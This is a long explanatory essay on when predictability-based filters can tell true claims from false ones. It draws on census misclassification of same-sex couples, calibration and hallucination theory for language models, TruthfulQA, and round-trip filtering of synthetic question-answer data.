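| 2010 census | Spouses | Unmarried partners |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite-sex couples | 56.5 million | 6.8 million |
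| Reported same-sex couples | 349,377 | 552,620 |
| Of these, probably opposite-sex | 217,648 | 37,885 |
| Probable errors per 1,000 opposite-sex couples | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Share of reported same-sex couples probably false | 62% | 7% |

Unmarried couples made errors slightly more often, but they produced far fewer false cases because there were only 6.8 million of them. These cases joined a much larger group of real same-sex couples.

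The design of the form caused many of the errors. When a household didn't return its form by mail, an interviewer visited and filled in a different form laid out as a grid. The grid produced about 10 false same-sex couples per 1,000 opposite-sex ones, compared with about 3 on the mailed form. The American Community Survey had dropped a similar grid from its mailed form in 2008 and improved its processing at the same time. Its estimate of same-sex spouses fell from 341,000 in 2007 to about 150,000.

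### First names as separate evidence

The Census Bureau had reason to suspect reports of same-sex marriage because such marriages were rare, but their rarity could not show which reports were wrong. The Bureau used first names to identify the errors, since staff had noticed forms on which, for example, a "Harold" was marked as female.

For each state, the Bureau calculated how often people with a given name were recorded as male, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It had to do this by state because the link between name and sex varies by region. The Pew Research Center (2011) reports that a person called Jean is probably a woman in Wyoming but may well be a man in Louisiana. O'Connell and Feliz counted a recorded sex as an error only if at least 95 percent of people with that name in the state were of the other sex, which excluded names such as Kelly and Morgan.

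In Texas, the 2010 census recorded 31,763 couples made up of two men. The householder had a woman's name by this standard in 2,193 of them, and the partner did in 7,193. Since 35 couples were in both groups, there were 9,351 probable errors, or 29 percent. Most married couples list the husband as householder, so a husband and wife usually turn into two men through a mistake about the second person listed. In a 2004 test census in Queens, New York, O'Connell and Lofquist found the reverse among couples recorded as female spouses. The householder's name usually conflicted with the recorded sex, as one would expect if the householder was really the husband.

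Some respondents might also have marked the wrong relationship. On the form, the box for a son or daughter was directly below the one for a husband or wife, so some of the "spouses" could have been the householder's children. But the householders in Texas were typically only a year or two older than their partners.

Predicting sex from first name also relies on what is typical, so it would wrongly flag a woman who really is named Harold. It is useful here because marking the wrong box for sex doesn't change the name. Both the name and the recorded sex can be wrong, but rarely for the same reason.

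Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records*, tested the method against Social Security files. When a name met the 95 percent standard, the sex it implied usually agreed with the file in 97 to 99 percent of cases. Between 12 and 15 percent of people had names that were missing, unique or too ambiguous to use. Of the reported same-sex married couples they could match to the files, 73 percent were opposite-sex, even more than the names had suggested. Some of the matches are probably wrong because they were made without using Social Security numbers, and the files also contain errors. Still, both checks suggest that well over half of the reports were mistakes.

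A check can work well on a group with many errors and fail on everybody else. In the imaginary region, suppose that names conflict with the recorded sex in 98 percent of the wrong records and 1 percent of the correct ones. Among the roughly 8,000 reported same-sex marriages, the check flags 4,900 errors and 30 real same-sex couples, so 99 percent of the flagged records are wrong. Among the couples recorded as opposite-sex, it flags about 9,950 correct records and perhaps 15 same-sex couples recorded as opposite-sex by mistake, so less than 0.2 percent of the flagged records are wrong.

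O'Connell and Gooding report that names conflicted with the recorded sex in about 1 to 2 percent of opposite-sex couples in the test census. If the Bureau had corrected every such conflict in the 2000 census, it would have created between 0.6 and 1.2 million additional same-sex couples, against an official count of about 0.6 million. It would have been sensible to use names to remove couples wrongly recorded as same-sex, but correcting all couples' records this way would have wrongly added many others to that group.

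### Another look at the earlier counts

The errors also cast doubt on Fields and Clark's explanation of the 1998 results. For every 1,000 opposite-sex married couples, Sacramento had 7.3 reported same-sex marriages and South Carolina had 7.8. For unmarried partners, the figures were 129 and 45. If most of the reported marriages had been real, they would probably have differed between the two places as the partnerships did. A steady rate of marking errors would produce roughly equal figures, and would also explain why so many of the reported same-sex spouses had children. This is an inference from Fields and Clark's counts, and it can't separate the real couples from the false ones.

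Black and colleagues used children to estimate the mixture in the 2000 census. They looked at couples recorded as two women in which the Bureau had changed the marital status of both partners, a sign that they had probably reported being married. Of these, 52.0 percent had children. Given their ages, education and ethnicity, one would expect 55.2 percent if they were all opposite-sex married couples and 21.7 percent if they were all same-sex couples. If *s* is the share that were really same-sex, then:

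0.520 = 0.217 × s + 0.552 × (1 − s)

This gives s = 0.096, so about 90 percent were misclassified. The same calculation for men gives 83 percent.

The estimate of the share misclassified assumes that same-sex couples who call themselves married have children no more often than other same-sex couples of similar age and background. Fields and Clark suspected that they do have children more often. But even if 40 percent of the women who called themselves married had children, instead of 21.7 percent, the share misclassified would fall only to about 79 percent.

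An earlier estimate by the Bureau's own researchers was much lower. When an interviewer entered a same-sex spouse on a computer in the American Community Survey, a message asked the interviewer to confirm the answer. O'Connell and Lofquist treated the confirmed answers as correct and used them to estimate how many errors the paper forms contained. They estimated that about 118,000 of the 341,000 same-sex spouses reported in 2007, roughly a third, were false cases. They stressed that this was a rough guide. The later comparison with Social Security files suggests that they trusted the interviews too much. In 2010, 46 percent of the couples whom interviewers had entered as same-sex spouses were opposite-sex in the files. The confirmation message didn't tell interviewers to read the question to the respondent.

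O'Connell and Feliz also applied the 2010 error rates to the 2000 census. Only 44,338 of the 253,377 reported same-sex spouse households remained, which means that about 83 percent were probably errors. The method is crude, and in six states it predicted more errors than there were reported cases. But it allows a rough comparison of the two editing rules:

| Rule | About 209,000 opposite-sex couples with an error | About 44,000 same-sex couples |
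|---|---|---|
| 1990: change one partner's sex | Recorded as opposite-sex and married | Recorded as opposite-sex and married |
| 2000: change the relationship | Recorded as same-sex and unmarried | Recorded as same-sex and unmarried |

The 1990 rule would have classified most of these couples correctly, but it would also have removed every real same-sex couple in the group. The 2000 rule kept the real couples in the count of same-sex households, along with false ones that outnumbered them by almost five to one. Black and colleagues call this an unintended consequence of an attempt to count same-sex couples better. They advised researchers to drop the suspicious records, while acknowledging that this would exclude the same-sex couples who considered themselves married.

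### Asking a better question

For 2010, the Bureau published corrected state estimates alongside the original counts but did not plan to recalculate the more detailed local tables. This time it also planned to mark the changed relationships in its public sample of records, so that researchers could find the couples who had reported being spouses.

The Census Bureau then changed the form to offer separate boxes for opposite-sex and same-sex spouses, and for opposite-sex and same-sex partners, starting with the American Community Survey in 2019 and the census in 2020. If a husband or wife accidentally ticks the wrong box for sex, making them look like a same-sex couple, that answer now contradicts the one about their relationship, so the error can be detected.

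An online form can show respondents the contradiction while they are still answering. They are prompted to confirm the relationship and each person's sex but can keep their original answers, so survey staff call the check a soft edit. In a large 2015 test, Kreider, Bates and Mayol-García (2017), in *Improving Measurement of Same-Sex Couple Households in Census Bureau Surveys*, found conflicting answers from 0.5 percent of opposite-sex married couples on paper and 0.03 percent online. In the imaginary region, that would reduce 5,000 errors to 300, fewer than the 3,000 real same-sex marriages. The check doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who answer online tend to be younger and better educated, and the online form inserts names into the question, asking how Mary is related to John instead of how a person is related to "person 1".

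*Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item* (Walker, Kreider and Taylor, 2022) reports that, among reported same-sex married couples in the American Community Survey, the share with at least one name that conflicted with the recorded sex fell from 44.0 percent in 2013 to 19.2 percent in 2018 and 3.2 percent in 2019. Much of the drop came before the new question, probably because more people were answering online. The Bureau now uses first names to settle remaining conflicts where possible. In 2019 it changed the recorded sex of about 331,000 people and the recorded relationship of about 226,000 to make their answers agree, so neither answer automatically overrides the other.

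Same-sex marriage has also become less rare. The Supreme Court legalised it in every state in 2015. The Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Couples Made Up 1.7% of All Coupled Households* (2023) reports that share for 2020, and the Williams Institute's *US Census Snapshots 2020* (2025) reports that more than half of same-sex couples were married in nearly every state. A report can become more credible as what it describes becomes more common. If the imaginary region had 10,000 real same-sex marriages instead of 3,000, the original 5,000 errors would make up a third of the reported total instead of 62 percent.

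In September 2026 the Bureau proposed new restrictions on demographic questions in the census. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, says they would bar the Bureau from asking about sexual orientation. The present form asks about a spouse's sex but not anyone's orientation, so the effect on the new boxes would depend on the wording and interpretation of the final rule.

### The teen-age widows of 1950

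Errors had also inflated a rare group in the 1950 census, whose tables contained a surprising number of widowed and divorced teenagers. The tables showed more widowed boys aged 14 than aged 15 or 16, although the number should rise with age. In a 1962 paper, *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows*, Coale and Stephan traced the excess to punched cards, on which the position of a hole represented an answer. On a small number of cards, an operator had punched some holes one column too far to the right, so the machine read part of one answer as the answer to another question. The same mistake inflated the number of American Indian males in certain age groups.

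Most of the misread cards belonged to people in much larger groups, so an error that was negligible among middle-aged adults could produce a large share of the country's recorded teenage widowers. The shifted column changed several answers in a consistent way, unlike a stray tick in the box for sex. Coale and Stephan could therefore recognise the error from the pattern across the tables, including in groups that had nothing to do with marriage.

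Better machines haven't removed the underlying problem. In a modern example from Kreider and Lofquist, the United States had about 49,000 widowed people aged 15 to 29 in 2012. If 0.1 percent of older widows and widowers mistakenly gave an age under 30, the younger group would grow by nearly 15,000, or about 30 percent. Women with degrees in law or medicine were another small group in the 1990 census. Black and colleagues cite an earlier check in which only 45 percent of the women recorded as having a professional degree had one.

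In such cases an agency can reasonably suspect every record in the rare group, and replacing them all may reduce the total number of mistakes. If the imaginary region recorded all 8,000 reported same-sex couples as opposite-sex, it would have 3,000 wrong records instead of 5,000, but it would also report no same-sex marriages. An agency that knows the error rate can do better without changing any records. It can subtract the expected 5,000 errors from the 8,000 reports and publish an estimate of 3,000, much as O'Connell and Feliz did for the 2000 census. To identify which 3,000 couples are actually same-sex, it needs evidence about each couple, such as their names or an answer to a second question.

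## When can predictability separate true claims from false ones?

A high reconstruction score is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims get high scores more often than false ones do. The comparison has to be between claims of the same kind, because a filter can work well on most claims and badly on a particular group. If k stands for the kind of case, such as novelists who write in an unexpected language, Bayes' rule becomes:

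odds(true | score, k) = [P(score | true, k) / P(score | false, k)] × odds(true | k)

The bracketed term is the *likelihood ratio*. A score raises the odds that a claim is true if its ratio is above 1, lowers them if the ratio is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is exactly 1. A single ratio calculated over all claims depends mostly on the common kinds of claim, so it can be well above 1 even if the ratio for a rare kind is below 1.

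### A filter that works on average

Suppose that a filter checks 1,000 claims, 800 of them true. It treats four groups differently:

| Kind of claim | Number | Share kept | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truths | 700 | 95% | 665 | 35 |
| Rare truths | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Plausible falsehoods | 80 | 60% | 48 | 32 |
| Odd falsehoods | 120 | 5% | 6 | 114 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 749 | 251 |

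Of the 749 remaining claims, 695 are true, so accuracy rises from 80 percent to about 93 percent. The filter keeps 87 percent of the true claims and 27 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which raises the odds that a claim is true from 4:1 to about 13:1.

Filtering also changes the mix of claims. Rare truths fall from 12.5 percent of the true claims to about 4 percent. Plausible falsehoods rise from 40 percent of the false claims (80 of 200) to about 89 percent (48 of 54), so anyone who checks the remaining claims by looking for something odd will find few of the errors.

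Rare truths and plausible falsehoods often concern the same cases. "Swedish" is a plausible but false answer for Marta Lind, the invented Stockholm novelist who writes in Finnish. Suppose, to keep things simple, that all the rare truths and plausible falsehoods concern cases in which the usual answer is wrong, and that all the other claims concern cases in which it is right:

| | Usual answer is right | Usual answer is wrong |
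|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 820 | 180 |
| True before filtering | 85% | 56% |
| True among those kept | 99% | 38% |
| True among those discarded | 23% | 69% |
| Likelihood ratio for passing | 19 | 0.5 |

In exceptional cases, the claims the filter discards are more accurate than the ones it keeps. Someone who knew which cases were exceptional could reverse the filter's decisions on them, but they couldn't identify those cases from the score alone. Similarly, the Census Bureau couldn't tell which reports were wrong from the rarity of same-sex marriages alone.

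The result also depends on where the errors come from. If all 200 falsehoods were plausible, the filter would keep 120 of them, and accuracy would rise only to 85 percent. This could easily happen when a language model writes the claims, because its mistakes tend to look like ordinary text.

### Facts that the context cannot predict

Some true claims are neither typical nor unusual. If a claim gives Lind's birthday as 14 May, nothing about Stockholm or novels helps predict the date. A sensible second model gives every day of the year a probability of about 1/365, which is a log-probability of −5.9. The right date and the 364 wrong ones get the same score, so the likelihood ratio is 1. That score is lower than the −4.61 for "Finnish", so a threshold that rejects the true claim about her language would reject every possible birthday, while a threshold below −5.9 would accept them all.

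Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule. One of their arbitrary examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because it had good reviews. "Sandwich" is easy to predict after "tuna", but almost any made-up sentence of this sort would be false. A predictability score averaged over all the words would partly measure how ordinary the wording is, and true and invented accounts of a lunch share that wording.

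Kalai and Vempala proved that a language model that predicts text well will also produce false statements about arbitrary facts. The proof assumes that the model is roughly *calibrated*, meaning that the statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays have not appeared at all. A model that imitates the text closely will write about such people in about 20 percent of its own birthday mentions, and nearly all the dates it gives for them will be wrong.

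Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In a simplified setting where every answer is arbitrary, they proved that with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that give a fact found nowhere else in the training data, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20 percent and N is a billion, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19 percent minus δ. For country capitals, which appear repeatedly in the training text, s is close to zero and the formula sets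 no minimum error rate. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. The result applies to a model that has only been trained to predict text, and later training can teach it to admit that it doesn't know.

Part of the proof treats the model as a filter that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/m, where m is the number of possible wrong answers. The test set is half true answers and half errors drawn at random. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a filter. Suppose a birthday is missing from the training text and the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the filter rejects the right date along with the wrong ones and is wrong on half of the test set. A deployed filter may face a harder test, because real errors are often more plausible than random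 ones.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns used simulations to test how false statements depend on the share of facts a model sees only once in training. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), the results followed Kalai and Vempala's prediction. Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by deliberately making a model less calibrated, so that it concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well. That leaves less probability for everything else, including true facts the model rarely or never saw.

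Asking a model the same question several times can expose guesses about arbitrary facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In their 2026 paper they tested a filter based on such disagreement with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the filter kept the first answer, and otherwise it withheld both. The published scores imply these results:

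| Model | Correct, unfiltered | Correct, filtered | Wrong, unfiltered | Wrong, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the filter, GPT-5 gives about 86 percent as many correct answers as without it and about 32 percent as many wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The ratio is only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, which declined to answer about a third of the questions even without the filter. A wrong answer passes the filter when the model gives it twice, so the filter cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

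### Common misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are one source of such repeated mistakes. TruthfulQA, the 2021 test with the broken-mirror question, showed early on that language models easily predict misconceptions. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model answered 58 percent of them truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant.

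In a second version of the test, Lin and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to true and false answers, which is a reconstruction score with the question as context. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. Larger models did better on questions with the same sentence structure but no underlying misconception, so the wording of the questions does not seem to explain their poor results. However, Lin and colleagues chose the questions to be difficult. For more than half of the final set, they discarded candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The result shows that a probability score can fail completely on misconceptions, but not how often it would fail on everyday claims.

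Current models do much better. A 2025 update, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reports that the most capable models now often score best. It introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably close to human performance. Part of the improvement comes from training after the text-prediction stage, which Kalai and colleagues say reduces common misconceptions. A filter built on a model without that training may not benefit.

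TruthfulQA is also easier than it looks, because an answer's style often gives away whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that used only six features of the answers' style, such as length and the number of negative words. It told true answers from false ones 68.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Negative words were the most useful clue, because the true answer to a question about a misconception often begins by denying something. The researchers then had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer had the longer, more cautious style and the true one was a bare statement. A classifier based on the language model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA chose correctly on only 27 percent of these pairs, compared with 63 percent of naturally worded ones. When they trained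 it on a version of TruthfulQA without the pairs whose style gave away the most, its accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45 percent. Negative wording is therefore evidence of truth in most of TruthfulQA, but it is misleading where the usual pattern reverses.

### Training on right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Misconceptions differ from truths in style, subject and how often people repeat them, so TruthfulQA can't show whether a consistent pattern alone makes a falsehood easy to predict. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, separated these influences by training small language models from scratch on artificial mathematics.

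The main training text contained 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, each incorrect solution contained a random error. In the other, the incorrect solutions to all problems of a type followed the same false rule, producing coherent errors. In an example from the paper, the correct simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and a random error might give 2x + 11. A false rule might be to multiply only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5 here and a similar mistake in every other problem of this type.

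Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for the correct solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)]

Right and wrong solutions were equally common in training, so a model that merely reproduces their frequencies scores 50 percent. Krestnikov repeated the experiment with models of four sizes:

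| Parameters | Share against all random errors | Share against one random error | Pairs in which the correct solution scored higher | Share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model assigned the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors and 48.8 percent against the consistent false rule, so predictability modestly favored the truth only in the first case. The second figure is slightly below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3 percent.

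Small models also give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so their low figures in the first column don't mean that they preferred errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the share should have been 100 percent, but the smallest model scored 64.1 percent and the largest 99.7. With a second set of training texts, built differently, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.4 percent against random errors, and the preference for correct solutions already appeared at 12 million parameters.

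The two middle columns show the more usual measures, which compare the correct solution with a single wrong one. Suppose there are ten possible errors, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but not which error goes with which problem. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each error. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any one error, although it is only as probable as all the errors combined. At 86 million parameters, the share against all errors was 9 points above 50, while the two pairwise measures were 28 and 37 points above 50.

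Krestnikov originally made this mistake too. An earlier version of the paper relied on an experiment in which each problem's error came from one of several false rules, chosen at random. With two rules, the correct solution won 79 percent of the comparisons, up from 47 percent with one. Krestnikov took this as evidence that models filter out errors when they cannot predict which rule applies. But the correct solution's share of the total probability had hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, so the model had only divided the same probability between two wrong answers, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

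### Why scattered errors help a filter

These experiments measure which answers training makes probable. Krestnikov did not build a filter or test commercial models, which are far larger, so the consequences for filters are an inference.

A filter normally scores one claim at a time, so it benefits from the same splitting of probability among errors that made the pairwise measures misleading. In the example with ten errors, the correct solution has a log-probability of −0.69 and each wrong one has −3.00. A threshold of −2 would separate them, even though the correct solution is no more probable than all the wrong ones combined. If the wrong solutions all followed one rule instead, the correct and wrong solutions would both have a log-probability of −0.69, and no threshold could separate them.

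A reconstruction score can therefore identify true claims if the model concentrates its probability on the true answer and spreads the rest over many false ones. This condition fails for Lind's birthday, where the model spreads its probability over many dates including the true one, and for a popular misconception, where it puts too much probability on one false answer. Methods that choose labels because they predict one another have a similar problem, since a false rule can make its own labels easy to predict.

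### Errors that a model can learn

Some errors follow a pattern but are harder to predict than those produced by one fixed rule. Krestnikov tested these with a *selector*, a rule that determines which wrong answer goes with each problem. The false solutions added an amount from a ten-entry table to the result of a multiplication. In the easiest version, the last digit of one visible number determined the amount. If the table's entry for 7 were +4, for instance, every problem with a 7 in that position would get an answer that was 4 too high. Harder versions used the sum of two or three digits. In another version, the amount depended on all the visible numbers, and no model learned the pattern.

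In every version, Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share against the same family of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers. This avoided the problem with the earlier experiments, in which the number of wrong answers had changed along with their predictability. The results for a model with 474 million parameters, on problems it had not seen in training, were:

| What determined the wrong answer | Correct answer's share against all possible wrong answers | Against the wrong answer used |
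|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | – |
| All visible numbers | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Three digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| Two digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| One digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The share was about 55 percent when errors were random and about 43 percent when the model could learn the selector. Krestnikov found a similar contrast in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The share below 50 percent doesn't prove that the model had come to prefer false answers, since it might have been less sure of the correct arithmetic. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the trained models, so no one could check. The models also trained on different sets of problems.

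The last column matters more for a filter because it compares the correct answer with the false one that a claim would contain. The correct answer was about eleven times as probable as the false one when three digits determined the error, but only about twice as probable when a single digit did. The easier the error pattern was to learn, the smaller the gap in which a filter could set a threshold between the two.

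Predictability does not fully explain the results. The model favored correct solutions over those that followed one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. At 86 million parameters, it assigned 55.6 percent of the probability to the correct solution when the two were compared, and Krestnikov could not explain why this rule differed from the others. With a consistent error in ordinary text, however, the models did not favor the truth. Krestnikov trained them on an equal mix of original Wikipedia paragraphs and altered ones in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". They scored the true paragraph higher in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs, no better than chance.

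Outside such experiments, true and false versions of a claim are rarely equally common. When 80 percent of the solutions in Krestnikov's training text followed the same false rule, the model scored the false solution higher in 90 percent of pairs. When the text instead had four different random errors for every correct solution, and so was also 80 percent false, a model with 86 million parameters still scored the correct solution higher in 76 percent of pairs.

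## What does round-trip filtering keep and throw away?

Developers often have language models write training data for other models, and some of what they write is wrong. *Round-trip filtering* looks for the errors by having another model answer each question again:

1. One model reads a passage and writes a question with its answer.
2. A second model reads the passage and the question, without the answer, and gives its own answer.
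3. The filter keeps the pair if the two answers match and discards it if they don't.

*Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. One model picks a short phrase from a passage as the answer, and another writes a question to fit it. In the paper's example, the passage says that Boston played in baseball's first modern World Series in 1903. The chosen answer is "1903", and the generated question is when the Red Sox first went to the World Series. A third model, given the passage and the question, also answers "1903", so the pair is kept.

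In round-trip filtering, the answer serves as the hidden claim and the passage and question as its context, so the reconstruction score can only be yes or no.

### Agreement with a passage

Marta Lind, the invented Stockholm novelist, writes in Finnish, but suppose a passage wrongly gives her language as Swedish. One model generates a question about which language she writes in, with "Swedish" as the answer. A second model, given the same passage, also answers "Swedish", so the filter keeps the false claim. If the passage correctly gives Finnish, the second model will probably copy that, even though Finnish is unusual for a Stockholm novelist. Round-trip filtering can therefore keep unusual facts that a model would get wrong from memory, as long as the passage states them clearly.

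False passages do little harm if the aim is to train a model to find answers in a text. In *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) used a large version of GPT-2 to invent passages in the style of Wikipedia, then generated and filtered questions about them. A model trained on this data gave exactly the expected answer to 88.4 percent of test questions (a measure called *exact match*), the same as a model trained on questions about real Wikipedia passages. A model trained on human-written questions scored 87.7 percent. Better training results are therefore weak evidence that a filter selects true claims.

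A pair can also pass when its question misstates what the passage says. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes a passage about a cancer marker that gives a 95 percent confidence range for the marker's specificity. The paper's model generated a question asking for the range of the "mutation analysis" instead. The printed passage contains only one such range, so a second model would probably give it as the answer too.

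### What the first manual check implies

Alberti and colleagues checked 90 pairs by hand. Of the 46 that the filter had kept, 18 (39 percent) were correct, compared with 7 (16 percent) of the 44 it had discarded.

To estimate how many correct pairs the filter loses, we also need to know how many pairs it discards overall. With models trained on one collection of human-written questions, it kept 2.4 million of 8 million pairs, or 30 percent. With models trained on another, it kept 3.2 million, or 40 percent. Alberti and colleagues don't say which set the hand-checked pairs came from, so the table applies their results to both:

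| | Filter keeps 30% | Filter keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 23% | 25% |
| Correct after filtering | 39% | 39% |
| Share of correct pairs discarded | 49% | 38% |
| Share of wrong pairs discarded | 76% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio for passing | 2.2 | 1.9 |

A correct pair is about twice as likely to pass the filter as a wrong one, but most of the pairs it keeps are still wrong. At the 30 percent rate, the filter would keep about 940,000 of the correct pairs and discard the other 890,000 or so.

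These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct pairs is about 26 to 54 percent among kept pairs and 8 to 29 percent among discarded pairs. The samples are just large enough to suggest that the filter does better than chance, but it could discard from about a fifth to two thirds of the correct pairs. Alberti and colleagues don't describe the correct pairs that were discarded, so we can't tell whether they were unusual.

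Current models write better questions, so a larger share of items is good before filtering, but the filter can also discard more good items. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports a similar check on pairs of AI-agent outputs, where a synthetic label says which output is better. Filtering raised the share of labels that matched the majority of three human annotators from 73.3 to 84.6 percent. However, 14 of 36 pairs that the first filter rejected had valid labels.

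### Good questions that fail

Puri and colleagues measured what filtering does to the usefulness of the data. They compared questions about answers that a model had picked with questions about answers that people had picked:

| Filtering | Pairs, model-picked answers | Exact match | Pairs, human-picked answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 229,297 | 79.1 | 42,472 | 83.4 |
| Round trip | 93,866 | 86.3 | 24,310 | 84.0 |
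| Two questions per answer, then round trip | 184,992 | 87.1 | 47,772 | 85.6 |

When a model picked the answers, filtering raised exact match by 7.2 points even though it removed more than half of the data. When people picked them, it raised exact match by only 0.6 points and discarded 43 percent of the pairs. The human-picked answers were all good, although some of the questions may not have been. An older model, which needed more training data, fell from 79.0 to 76.5 after filtering.

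Their remedy was to write two questions for each answer and test them separately, so that a good answer could still be kept if one question failed. The filter keeps both questions if both pass. In the experiment with human-picked answers, the first questions passed 57 percent of the time and the second ones 55 percent. If the two results were independent, at least one question would pass for about 81 percent of the answers. The real share is probably lower, because both questions are likely to fail when the answer is hard to find in the passage.

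Whether a pair passes also depends on the filter model. A model with 1.2 billion parameters let through 39 percent more questions about human-picked answers than one with 345 million. Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger model could answer more of the valid questions. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the older model was about as small as the 345-million-parameter one but let through nearly as many questions as the largest model.

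Shakeri and colleagues also worried about good pairs that are too difficult for the filter model. They replaced the yes-or-no test with the answer's log-probability under the model that generated it, and kept the highest-scoring pairs for each passage. This avoids a fixed pass mark, but a difficult question can still be dropped in favor of an easier one about the same passage.

Losing difficult questions matters most when the data is meant to teach a model to handle them. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a question generator partly on questions that people had designed to fool existing models. They had six copies of a question-answering model, trained from different random starting points, answer the generated questions. Requiring all six to give the original answer left 250,188 of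 about 567,000 question-answer pairs.

Their alternative was to correct some of the answers instead of discarding the questions. They kept a pair if at least five models gave the original answer. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed with each other, they replaced the original answer with the one those models gave. They discarded the question only if no two models agreed. This left 528,694 pairs. The table shows exact match after training on each set, and after training on 15,000 pairs from each:

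| Test questions | All six correct | Relabelled | All six correct, 15,000 pairs | Relabelled, 15,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Written to fool a weak model | 55.1 | 53.9 | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Written to fool a stronger model | 45.8 | 47.5 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| Written to fool the strongest model | 31.9 | 35.2 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

Relabelling helped on the two hardest sets even with the same amount of data, so the strict filter had probably removed useful questions. The results don't show how many of the new answers were correct. Two of the six models could easily agree on a wrong answer, because models trained on the same data often share errors.

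### A filter trained on the data it filters

The filters above learned to answer questions from human-written examples. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PROMPTAGATOR*, had at most eight such examples per task, so they trained the filter on the generated data itself. They wanted to build search systems for tasks that differ in what counts as a relevant document. A filter trained on ordinary questions and answers wouldn't have suited one of these tasks, which was to find counterarguments to a given argument.

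Dai and colleagues had a large language model write eight queries for each of up to a million documents. They trained a search model on all the resulting query-document pairs, good and bad, and ran every query through it. They kept a query only if the search model ranked its source document first in the whole collection, then continued training on the remaining pairs. Filtering improved results on 8 of 11 datasets. The average gain was 2.5 points on a 100-point measure of how highly the model ranks relevant documents.

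The filtering worked even though the search model had also learned from the bad pairs. This is probably because the bad queries were wrong in different ways, like the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments, while the good ones repeatedly showed how a query relates to its source. If the language model had consistently written supporting arguments instead of counterarguments, the search model would have learned that pattern and the filter would have kept those queries. Dai and colleagues did not test such a case.

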